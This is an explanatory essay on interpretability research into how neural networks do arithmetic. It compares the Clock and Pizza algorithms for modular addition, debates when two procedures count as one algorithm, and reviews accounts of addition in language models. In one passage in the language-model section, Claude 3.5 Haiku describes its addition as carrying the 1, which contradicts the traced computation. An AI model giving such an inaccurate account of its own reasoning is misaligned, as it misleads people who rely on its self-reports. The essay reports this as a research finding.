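The Clock and Pizza formulas differ only by the distance factor, so each partly fits logits generated by the other. When *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial logits from each formula, the other explained 81% of their variance. The 75% figure therefore doesn't mean that Model A is three-quarters Clock, since even a pure Pizza network could appear to fit the Clock formula fairly well. The paper suggests checking how much the fit improves when Pizza terms are added to Clock terms. The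 improvement was 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits and at most 0.0012 for the networks in the paper, which also had distance irrelevance above 0.97. Those networks process a and b through separate weights instead of adding their embeddings, and Zhong and colleagues had also found very high distance irrelevance in a network of that kind.

The two measurements clearly separate Model A from Model B, but they don't always separate the two designs. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) recomputed them for many trained networks, using every combination of a, b and c for the gradients. Networks with constant attention overlapped with networks with ordinary attention on both measurements. This may not be a fault in the measurements, since they are meant to identify algorithms and a network with ordinary attention might have learned Pizza.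 Zhong and colleagues found one that had, after several tries with an unusually wide network. Its distance irrelevance was 0.156 and its gradient symmetricity was 99.5%. Because of the overlap, we can't infer a network's algorithm from its design.

### What decides which algorithm a network learns

To see what happens between the two designs, Zhong and colleagues introduced an *attention rate*, α, which mixes ordinary and constant attention:

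M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

M is the network's ordinary table of attention weights, and J is a table of ones. At α = 0 the network is like Model A, and at α = 1 it is like Model B. (Yip and colleagues describe the scale the other way round.) Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers with random values of α and kept those that got every validation example right.

The networks mostly scored as Pizza at low attention rates and as Clock at high rates, with a fairly sharp transition in between. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than attention, because an attention weight is a single number however wide the network is. This explanation fits the pattern, but they didn't test it separately.

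The result covers only a minority of the networks, because the main plots include only those whose embeddings formed clean circles. These were 34.31% of the one-layer transformers and 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. The other embeddings included lines and looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of those networks' algorithms for future work.

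Their test for circles was strict, though. It requires an average score of at least 99.5% over the first four principal components, so one irregular component is enough to exclude a network that might otherwise use Clock or Pizza. The 34.31% is therefore better read as the share of networks to which the two labels clearly apply than as the share that use circles at all. We don't know how many other algorithms the remaining two-thirds use.

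### Several Pizzas in one network

With one circle, Model A got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles (its first six principal components), it got 91.4%. Each circle supports its own copy of the Pizza algorithm, and the copies correct each other's errors because they fail on different pairs.

Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Suppose a and b differ by 10. At frequency 3 they are almost opposite each other, so the distance factor is only 0.03. At frequency 44 it is 0.13. But at frequency 17 it is 0.93, so that circle can determine the answer almost by itself.

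This is the addition pattern, and it shows why counting algorithms is awkward. The copies follow the same steps with different values of w, so in one sense Model A has a single algorithm. But the copies aren't interchangeable, as identical circuits would be, because one can fail at a distance of 10 where another succeeds.

Model A also has three smaller circles, which Zhong and colleagues call *accompanying pizzas*. Each has twice the frequency of one of the main circles. Its midpoint is already at the full angle w(a+b), so there is no need to double it, and its score is

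−cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c))

where w is the frequency of the main circle. The first factor equals 1 when the numbers are opposite each other on the main circle, which is exactly where the main Pizza fails. But it is negative when they are close together, so there the accompanying Pizza lowers the right answer's score. The two procedures therefore add on some inputs and compete on others.

The table applies this to the modulus-12 sums and shows the factor that multiplies cos(w(a+b−c)) in each case. The weight of 0.4 in the last column is made up for illustration.

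| Sum | Clock | Pizza | Accompanying Pizza | Pizza + 0.4 × accompanying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 0.97 | −0.87 | 0.62 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The accompanying circles hardly matter in the finished Model A. It scores 100% with all six circles, 99.7% with only the three main ones, and 16.7% with only the accompanying ones. Zhong and colleagues don't explain why the three main circles score higher than the first six components, which score 91.4%, but the largest components may not be the same three circles. The accompanying circles seem to matter more early in training. In a constant-attention network that had trained for 600 epochs, removing one lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training, later removes these circles.

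In Yip and colleagues' network, the same kind of correction changes which algorithm the network appears to use. Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency and more weakly to twice that frequency, and the weaker response contributes a term of the same form as the accompanying Pizza. The network had constant attention, so it couldn't have used attention to multiply, yet its complete logits fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. The contribution from the absolute-value part of the ReLU alone fitted Pizza better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for Clock.

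The last column of the table shows how this can happen. Pizza plus a correction is much more even across distances than Pizza alone, so it resembles Clock. A researcher who looked only at the final logits could easily mislabel Yip and colleagues' network. Zhong and colleagues would have been less likely to notice the problem in Model A, because isolating a circle deletes its accompanying circle.

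### Does any network run both Clock and Pizza?

Zhong and colleagues demonstrated several copies of Pizza in one network. They did not find Clock and Pizza side by side in one network, although the phrase "parallel implementations of multiple such algorithms" in their abstract is naturally read that way. Their conclusion describes the result as multiple copies of *an* algorithm.

*The Clock and the Pizza* discusses Clock–Pizza hybrids in one short paragraph, with the word "possibly" in its heading. It suggests that some networks lie between the two algorithms, because the two measurements change continuously with the attention rate, and notes that a network could do this by using some circles for Clock and others for Pizza. Neither the main text nor the appendices reverse-engineer such a network. The closest result is from a network with ordinary attention, which showed a Pizza-like pattern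 early in training. The pattern gradually faded, so the network may have changed from one algorithm to the other, which isn't evidence that a fully trained network has both.

Intermediate scores are weak evidence for hybrids, because both measurements describe the network as a whole. A network in which every circle does a little multiplication could get the same scores as one with two Clock circles and two Pizza circles. Corrections like those in Yip and colleagues' network could also raise distance irrelevance even if the network contains no Clock. A researcher could settle the matter by isolating each circle of an intermediate network in turn and checking whether some depend on distance while others don't.

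In Nanda and colleagues' original network, the two heads that multiply do so at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two heads have attention patterns that cancel out, so together they pass on little more than the sum of the two embeddings. At frequencies 14, 41 and 42, the MLP therefore seems to receive roughly what it would in the Pizza algorithm. However, its output at those frequencies fits the Clock terms at 93–97%, well above the 81% expected from plain Pizza. Nanda and colleagues wrote before anyone had described Pizza, so they had no reason to test for it, and I don't think their measurements settle which label fits those three frequencies.

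There is also some evidence that single neurons mix the two algorithms. In networks with ordinary attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some neurons combine a plain sum of waves in a and b, as in Pizza, with a term that requires multiplication, as in Clock, both at the same frequency. If networks mix the two this way, their circles can't be sorted into Clocks and Pizzas. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues don't regard these neurons as hybrids, because they argue that Clock and Pizza networks run the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* also argues this.

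## When two descriptions count as one algorithm

Experiments can settle part of the disagreement over whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm or two, because that part is about what trained networks do. The rest is about how much two procedures must differ to count as different algorithms, and computer scientists haven't agreed on that even for ordinary programs.

### Variants of Euclid's algorithm

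Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, discuss Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Most textbooks use division. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and 6 divides 12 exactly, so the answer is 6. Euclid used repeated subtraction, which gives 48 − 18 = 30, 30 − 18 = 12, 18 − 12 = 6, and 12 − 6 = 6. A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple. The multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, which is 6 away, and 6 divides 18, so this version reaches the answer without computing 12.

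People call all three the Euclidean algorithm, although their intermediate steps differ. Whether they should be counted as one algorithm depends on the purpose. The difference between division and subtraction matters to a child who has only learned to subtract, but much less to a mathematician who wants to extend the idea to polynomials.

A series of small changes can also turn one algorithm into another. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing one element, the pivot, and separating the smaller elements from the larger ones. Some versions use the median of three elements as the pivot, and most programmers would still call that quicksort. They would probably say the same of five or seven. But if the number grows to cover the whole list, finding the first pivot is nearly as much work as sorting. No single change along the way clearly creates a new algorithm. Blass and colleagues conclude that no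 precise yes-or-no relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm".

Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extremes, one where every program is its own algorithm and one where all programs that compute the same function are the same algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025, not the 2008 paper of the same title) rejects the second extreme because it equates a fast algorithm with a brute-force search. It instead proposes a distance between programs, using chains of rewrites that preserve what a program computes.

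### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Since 12 = 3 × 4, the exact method finds 10 + 3 modulo 12 like this:

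1. The sum leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, so the answer is 1, 4, 7 or 10.
2. The sum leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so the answer is 1, 5 or 9.
3. Only 1 is on both lists.

Each list is a coset, which here means a set of numbers with the same remainder. A neuron whose input follows a wave can detect a coset. With modulus 12 and frequency 4, cos(2π × 4x/12) is 1 when x is 0, 3, 6 or 9, and −0.5 for every other number.

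This doesn't work for a prime modulus such as 59, because 59 has no factors to split it into. McCracken and colleagues therefore loosen the definition. With modulus 12 and frequency 5, the wave is 1 at 0, 0.87 at 5 and 7, 0.5 at 2 and 10, and zero or negative everywhere else. The numbers 2, 7, 0, 5 and 10 form an *approximate coset*. To build one, start from a number c and take a few steps of size d in each direction:

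{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

If the frequency f and the modulus share no factor greater than 1, d is the number for which f × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by the modulus. Here d is 5, because 5 × 5 = 25, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 12.

A ReLU neuron that follows this wave is active only on the approximate coset. Adding several frequencies then identifies the right answer, much as step 3 does in the exact method. McCracken and colleagues call this the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*.

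They also prove how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network chooses m frequencies at random and gives candidate c the score

h(c) = Σ cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n), summed over the m frequencies

where n is the modulus. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong answer by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, this requires five frequencies when n is 59, seven when it is 590 and nine when it is 5,900. The requirement grows with the logarithm of n. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically across a wide range of moduli. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding were an exception, learning about n/2 frequencies. Adding an embedding or another layer greatly reduced the number, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

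They originally expected networks to learn the exact theorem when the modulus has factors. With modulus 66, the networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. But many networks learned only one such frequency, alongside others that gave approximate cosets, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike.

The approximate theorem rules out both a memorised table and ordinary addition followed by subtracting 59 when the total is too large, so it is informative that so many networks fit it. However, it describes what Clock and Pizza have in common, which is placing numbers on circles and adding up several frequencies. It does not specify how a network combines a and b, which is where the two algorithms differ. The proof uses the Clock score, without Pizza's distance factor.

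McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to breadth-first search, which explores a network of points by visiting all of a point's neighbours, then all of their neighbours, and so on. One program might use a linked list and another a queue, but both perform breadth-first search. This comparison works only if the data structure doesn't affect the order of the visits. If the queue is replaced with a stack, the program visits the newest waiting point first instead of the oldest, which makes it a depth-first search. Both searches find every reachable point, but only breadth-first search is guaranteed to find the shortest route. Computer scientists regard them as different algorithms, even though both fit the template "keep a list of points to visit, and don't visit any twice".

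Clock and Pizza are more like the second case. They pass through different intermediate points, and a single Pizza circle fails on pairs that a single Clock circle gets right. An appendix to the paper places the shared solution at Marr's computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves. If that is correct, Clock and Pizza can still be different algorithms.

### Do networks with ordinary attention run the Clock?

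Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice, because networks with ordinary attention also start by adding, as Pizza does. This implies that Clock and Pizza differ at some level of description, since otherwise one couldn't occur without the other.

The argument starts from the *simple neuron*. Before the ReLU, its value is one wave in a plus one wave in b:

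N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)

Here w is 2πf/n, and the phases φ_L and φ_R determine where the two waves peak. If a neuron's two phases are equal, a school identity gives

N(a, b) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

All such neurons at one frequency depend on the same two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint, so across all inputs the neurons' combined activity traces out a disc. If the two phases vary independently from neuron to neuron, the neurons depend on four numbers: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The activity then traces out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about how the phases vary, the activity of a group of simple neurons must form one of these two shapes.

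The theorem excludes the Clock mainly because it assumes that neurons are simple. The Clock has to multiply, and a simple neuron contains only a sum, so whether the Clock occurs depends on whether a network's neurons are in fact simple.

There is good evidence that they mostly are. McCracken and colleagues replaced the first-layer neurons of many networks with fitted waves of this kind, usually with no loss of accuracy. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined two networks released by Zhong and colleagues, one labelled Pizza and the other Clock. At the frequency studied in each network, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' values before the ReLU, and both networks showed the same disc. The neurons in both were most active when a and b were close together on the circle, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had associated with Pizza.

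The remaining 1% could still matter. Suppose a neuron adds two waves of height 1 and a smaller third wave that depends on a + b and so requires multiplication. The third wave could have a height of 0.14 and still account for only 1% of the variance. When a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, the first two waves nearly cancel. If the midpoint of a and b is 3% of the way from the centre to the rim, they leave a wave of height 0.06. The third wave would then be more than twice as large as the other two combined, on exactly the inputs where Pizza performs poorly.

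Some neurons in networks with ordinary attention contain a small product term, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention as a weak source of non-linearity. They don't repeat Zhong and colleagues' circle isolation experiment, in which the accuracy of the network with ordinary attention didn't depend on distance. It would be useful to know whether the small product terms explain that result. Nanda and colleagues' network also had two attention heads that multiplied, so "the Clock does not arise" is too strong unless it means only that no network is purely a Clock.

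### What the 703-network comparison measures

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Two designs were the transformers with constant and ordinary attention. The other two had no attention. One added the embeddings of a and b before an MLP, and the other concatenated them. For each neuron, the researchers recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. They then compared the designs using *maximum mean discrepancy*, a distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical.

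A figure caption gives the distance between the two attention designs as 0.0237, but the appendix gives 0.0338 for the same comparison. On either figure, they are closer to each other than the constant-attention design is to the additive MLP, at 0.0968. An appendix also applies the same kind of distance to Zhong and colleagues' two measurements:

| What the researchers compared | Constant and ordinary attention | Additive MLP and constant attention | Additive MLP and joined MLP |
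|---|---|---|---|
| Where neurons are most active | 0.0338 | 0.0968 | 0.2889 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.2078 | 0.7534 | 1.2488 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.7750 | 1.2725 | 1.3471 |

The earlier measurements therefore still separate the two attention designs as groups, with p-values of at most one in a million, even though individual networks overlap. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two designs are very close on every measurement. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own table, which labels the difference in gradient symmetricity "very strong".

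The new measurement also can't test whether the neurons are simple, because it reduces each one to a single pair of phases. That pair describes a simple neuron well but omits any product term. The measurement can still show that simple neurons in the two designs have similar phases.

### Does the same shape mean the same procedure?

If two networks both form a disc in their first layer, that narrows down the procedures they might be using but doesn't determine which one each uses. Both still have to double the midpoint's angle to get an answer, and one might rely more than the other on accompanying Pizzas.

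Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined later layers by counting the holes in the shapes that the activity forms. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and encloses a hollow space. In networks with up to three layers, the two attention designs and the additive MLP mostly went from a disc to a circle, sometimes with another disc in between. The joined MLP went directly from a torus to a circle. These changes across layers are better evidence of a common procedure than the first layer alone, but many different calculations can turn a disc into a circle.

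The paper also argues that even the joined MLP isn't fundamentally different, because all four designs approximate the same map from a torus to a circle. But this map takes the angles of a and b and returns the angle of a + b, so any correct method that puts the numbers on circles has to compute it, just as carrying and halving both compute 18 × 5. Two algorithms usually differ in how they divide the same map into intermediate steps. And if the disc and the torus belong to the same algorithm, shape can't be the test of whether two networks use the same algorithm.

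This work may be most useful for explaining the older measurements. The additive MLP and the joined MLP lie at opposite ends of both scales, which suggests the measurements largely reflect whether a neuron's two phases match. Networks with ordinary attention vary widely between the two ends. Describing them by their phases and product terms would be more precise than sorting them into Clocks and Pizzas.

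### The dispute over permutations

A similar dispute concerns networks that learn to multiply permutations, that is, to find the combined effect of two shuffles. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that these networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. This generalises the Clock, since adding two angles is the same as combining two rotations.

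In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on shuffles of five and six items and came to a different conclusion. Suppose we shuffle five cards twice and want to know whether the card that starts in position 5 ends in position 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some position. The second shuffle moves whichever card is in a particular position to position 1. If those two positions are the same, the card that started in position 5 ends in position 1.

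In Stander and colleagues' account, a neuron makes this comparison by adding two numbers that cancel only when the positions match. One shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the middle position, and the other contributes the same code with the signs reversed. A ReLU also outputs zero when the total is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with all the signs reversed. The two neurons both output zero only when the positions match. There are 25 combinations of starting and final position, and checking them all identifies any shuffle of five cards. The shuffles that pass one check form a coset.

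Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. The matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of learned vectors. For five cards, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and shuffling the cards shuffles the vectors. The shuffles that move one given vector onto another form a coset, which connects the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had noticed to the cosets that Stander and colleagues had noticed.

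Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a program that proves a lower limit on a network's accuracy. Without any information about the mechanism, such a program has to try every input, so a good explanation should make the proof faster. For shuffles of five items, their proof was three times faster than trying every input, but it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks. They couldn't get a useful limit from the earlier explanations alone. This favours the new explanation, although a better program might have got more from the earlier ones.

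Wu and colleagues reconciled the two accounts by giving a more detailed description that includes both as partial views, whereas the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem reconciles Clock and Pizza by leaving out detail. Both approaches can be legitimate, but only the more detailed description explains why researchers saw different things in the same kind of network. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group operation use exact or approximate cosets, but their experiments cover only modular addition.

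### Sun and Toneva's criterion

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a formal criterion for equivalence. It defines an interpretation as a simplified causal model of a network at a chosen level of detail. An interpretation's implementations are all the circuits that fit it, given a set of permitted ways to match a circuit's parts to the causal model's variables. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

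An approximate version measures how far apart the two sets of implementations are. Each implementation of either interpretation has a distance to the nearest implementation of the other, and the largest of these distances (the Hausdorff distance) must be below some threshold.

Sun and Toneva also prove that the level of detail has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, any two networks with the same outputs share the interpretation "take the input and return the correct output". Any two algorithms for the same task therefore count as one if the description is coarse enough, so it matters how much that description still rules out.

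Their practical test, *Congruity*, compares two networks without anyone having to interpret them first. It makes variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the behaviour, and then compares internal activity. The score is 0 if a network is always more similar to its own variant than to the other network, and 1 if this is true only half the time.

They checked the test on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for this, four that sort the list first and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same procedure got high scores. Pairs with different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, while pairs with one sorting and one counting procedure scored 0.01. The test therefore measures degrees of similarity, which suits the quicksort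 example better than a yes-or-no answer.

On the indirect object task, the average score was 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Earlier circuit studies had also found a difference between the families. But models in one family also share training data and design choices, so a high score within a family isn't clear evidence of a shared algorithm.

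Sun and Toneva didn't test modular addition, but their definition can be applied to Clock and Pizza by hand. Suppose the chosen level includes the combined point that each algorithm computes from a and b. Modulo 12, 2 + 6 and 1 + 7 both equal 8. The Clock gives both sums the same combined point. In Pizza, the midpoint of 2 and 6 is halfway between the centre and the rim, while the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre. Copying the combined point from the first sum into the second changes nothing in a Clock circuit, but in a Pizza circuit it turns a tie among the possible answers into the right answer, so the two algorithms aren't equivalent at this level.

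If the modulus is odd, no midpoint falls exactly on the centre, so we can turn any midpoint into the Clock point by doubling its angle and moving it out to the rim. If the matching rules are flexible enough to permit this step, a Pizza circuit might also count as an implementation of the Clock. The two sets of implementations would still differ, because a Clock circuit can't count as an implementation of Pizza. All pairs with the same sum have the same Clock point, so we can't recover the distance between a and b from it.

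The two descriptions still differ if they leave out the combined point, because the distance factor also affects the scores at each frequency. They count as one algorithm if they include only which answers each frequency favours, not how strongly, which is roughly the level of detail in the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. That is enough detail to predict how many frequencies a new network will learn, but not which sums will fail when a researcher isolates one circle.

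The trained networks could still be more alike than the two algorithms are. Congruity measures how well a linear map can turn one network's activity into another's. If networks with ordinary attention form the same disc as those with constant attention, their congruity might be high, even though Clock and Pizza aren't equivalent.

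## Language models that add up or choose between algorithms

The networks in the dispute over Clock and Pizza learned only modular addition, whereas large language models learn ordinary addition as a by-product of predicting text. Researchers have given three descriptions of how language models add: two parallel paths, the rotation of a helix, and a large collection of narrow rules.

### Two paths for 36 + 59

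In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the model's MLPs with a more interpretable component and then graphs which features influence which others on a single prompt.

The graph for 36 + 59 contains two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. It goes from a feature for numbers ending in 9, through a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, to a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

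Neither path carries the 1. The school method needs a carry because it works out the tens digit separately, but the first path estimates the whole sum at once. Yet when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same addition features. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which is a different process from learning to add. Siegler could rely on children's reports of their strategies because the reports fitted their solution times, but Claude's report does not fit the graph of its computation.

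The researchers also intervened on the last-digit path in a text with no plus sign, where Claude was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

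Neither of the two paths computes the task by itself, though they look like an example of addition because each raises the logits of some answers and the model sums the results. Suppose the size path adds 2 to the logit of every number from 88 to 97, and the last-digit path adds 2 to the logit of every number ending in 5. Then 95 gets 4, while 92 and 85 get 2 each, so the margin is 2. Without the size path, 95 ties with 85 and 105. Without the last-digit path, it ties with every other number from 88 to 97. The margin is 0 if either path or both are removed, so the interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, a positive value, which is what two parts of a single procedure produce.

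"Claude's algorithm for 36 + 59" therefore has to mean the combination of the size path and the last-digit path. Neither path gives the answer alone, just as neither list of candidates does in the Chinese Remainder Theorem. This account also predicts that a failure of the size path would give answers that are wrong by a multiple of ten, such as 85, and that a failure of the last-digit path would give near misses such as 94.

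The evidence is incomplete because the substitute component only approximates the real MLPs, and the graphs leave out cases where a feature acts by changing which tokens an attention head reads from. The researchers measured when each feature is active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but a feature can be active on a sum without contributing to the answer.

Zhou and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar division of labour in a version of GPT-2 XL that they fine-tuned on arithmetic, according to *Close enough?* (2026), a paper on multiplication errors. The model's MLP layers approximated the size of the answer, while its attention layers computed remainders.

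### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three open models on the same 10,000 sums. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They found that each model's activations for a number a are close to a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term is a straight line, and each period T adds a circle. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure, with all its circles, a helix.

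The researchers tested whether GPT-J uses this structure by running it on a sum with the wrong first number and patching in the activation for the right one. At the best layer, the real activation raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34. A reconstruction from the helix alone raised it by 7.21, one from principal components by 6.13, and one from powers of a by 3.09. Deleting the helix from the activation did about as much damage as deleting the whole activation.

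They propose that the models then run the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into logits.

The helix helps to explain the two paths in Claude. In the Clock algorithm, a circle of period T gives a candidate answer c the score cos(2π(c − a − b)/T). For 36 + 59, the circles of period 10 and 100 give these scores:

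| Candidate | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 94 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.81 |
| 85 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.81 |

The period-10 circle can't distinguish 95 from 85, and the period-100 circle barely distinguishes it from 94. Between them they separate it from both. One circle does the work of Claude's last-digit path and the other does the work of its size path. (The circles of period 2 and 5 make the last digit clearer still.)

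But the evidence doesn't fully support the name "Clock". Clock and Pizza differ in how they combine a and b, and Kantamneni and Tegmark write that they couldn't isolate this step. They assume that the MLPs use the Clock's trigonometric identities. Finding a helix for a + b doesn't distinguish the two algorithms, because Pizza ends up at the same angle. They also allow that the Clock could be one method in an ensemble. The helix for a + b explained less of Llama's behaviour than of the other two models', and they think this may be because Llama's MLPs are designed differently.

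### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that language models do arithmetic with many narrow rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than with a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

Their main example is Llama 3 8B doing addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They first found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 96%. They then narrowed it to the 200 most important neurons (about 1.5%) in each of 16 later layers and plotted which problems activated each neuron.

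Many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron activated on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to whether the first number was even, or to the remainder of the answer. A problem such as 226 − 68 fits several of these rules. Each rule adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they raise it enough to make 158 the answer.

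An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one rule. It accepted a match if the problems that activated a neuron overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule covers, so the rules describe many of the neurons only roughly.

The removal experiments are stronger evidence that the rules add up. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems that the rule covers, and usually by less on other problems. Removing neurons for several of a problem's rules lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons from each layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of random neurons from the bag had a far smaller effect. The model can often still solve a problem without one of its rules, but as with Claude's two paths, no single rule is an algorithm for the task.

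### Whether the three accounts conflict

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the helix and the heuristics can't simply belong to different models. The choice of problems explains some of the disagreement. Kantamneni and Tegmark mostly studied addition, and their helix did worse than ordinary principal components on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations. Nikankin and colleagues covered all four arithmetic operations, and about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that one. But both teams studied addition, so the choice of problems can't explain all of the disagreement.

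Most of the remaining difference comes from the level of description. Kantamneni and Tegmark also looked at individual neurons in GPT-J, and modelled each one's input as a sum of waves in a, b and a + b, again with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. If a neuron's input is mainly a period-10 wave in a + b, and the neuron is active only near the peak, it responds to sums with a particular last digit, which is one of the rules in the bag of heuristics. With a period of 100, the same kind of neuron would respond to a range of answers. The heuristics could therefore be a description of the helix at the level of single neurons.

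The deletion experiment supports this. If the heuristic neurons in GPT-J had another source of information about the numbers, the model should have kept some of its ability to add after losing the helix, but it kept hardly any. This result doesn't prove there is only one procedure, because two procedures could both start from the helix, just as Clock and Pizza both start from circles. But nobody has found an intervention that breaks the helix calculation and leaves the heuristics working, so for addition the evidence favours a single computation that can be described in two ways.

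The accounts differ on how general the procedure is. Exact rotation would give the right answer to every sum in the test, but GPT-J got almost a fifth wrong. The fitted waves reproduced only about three-quarters of the real neurons' performance. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to make mistakes when a problem matched too few rules, but the problems it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons, on average, than the ones it got right. However, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the problems it got wrong. This suggests a procedure that covers the whole range imprecisely, which is compatible with both a noisy rotation and a bag of imperfect rules.

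*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) treats the two accounts as compatible and examines what happens outside the training range. It reports that in a Llama-3.2-1B model fine-tuned on arithmetic, a simple classifier could read the last digits of both numbers from the activations at the answer position, but could hardly read the last digit of their sum. Accuracy collapsed on longer numbers even when the representation improved. Circles that work well for numbers below 100 evidently don't give the model a procedure for adding numbers of any length.

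The results may not carry over to other models either. GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 all treat numbers such as 59 as one token. Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into separate digits and so needs extra steps to combine them, as Kantamneni and Tegmark point out. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds periodic number representations across many language models, but less consistently in models trained on addition from scratch. In those models, whether the periodic structure appeared depended on how the tokeniser split numbers. When every number was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representation the model learned depended on the training method.

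All three accounts describe "the model's algorithm" for addition as a sum of parts, but they differ in how finely they divide it, into two paths, several circles or hundreds of neurons.

### Recalling a fact or copying a false one

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B prompts designed to put two procedures in conflict, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model that recalls the fact continues with "Apple", and one that copies from the prompt continues with "Google".

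Either answer is defensible because the prompt begins with "Redefine". Strictly speaking, these are therefore procedures for two tasks, "state the fact" and "follow the prompt", which have the same answer whenever the prompt is true.

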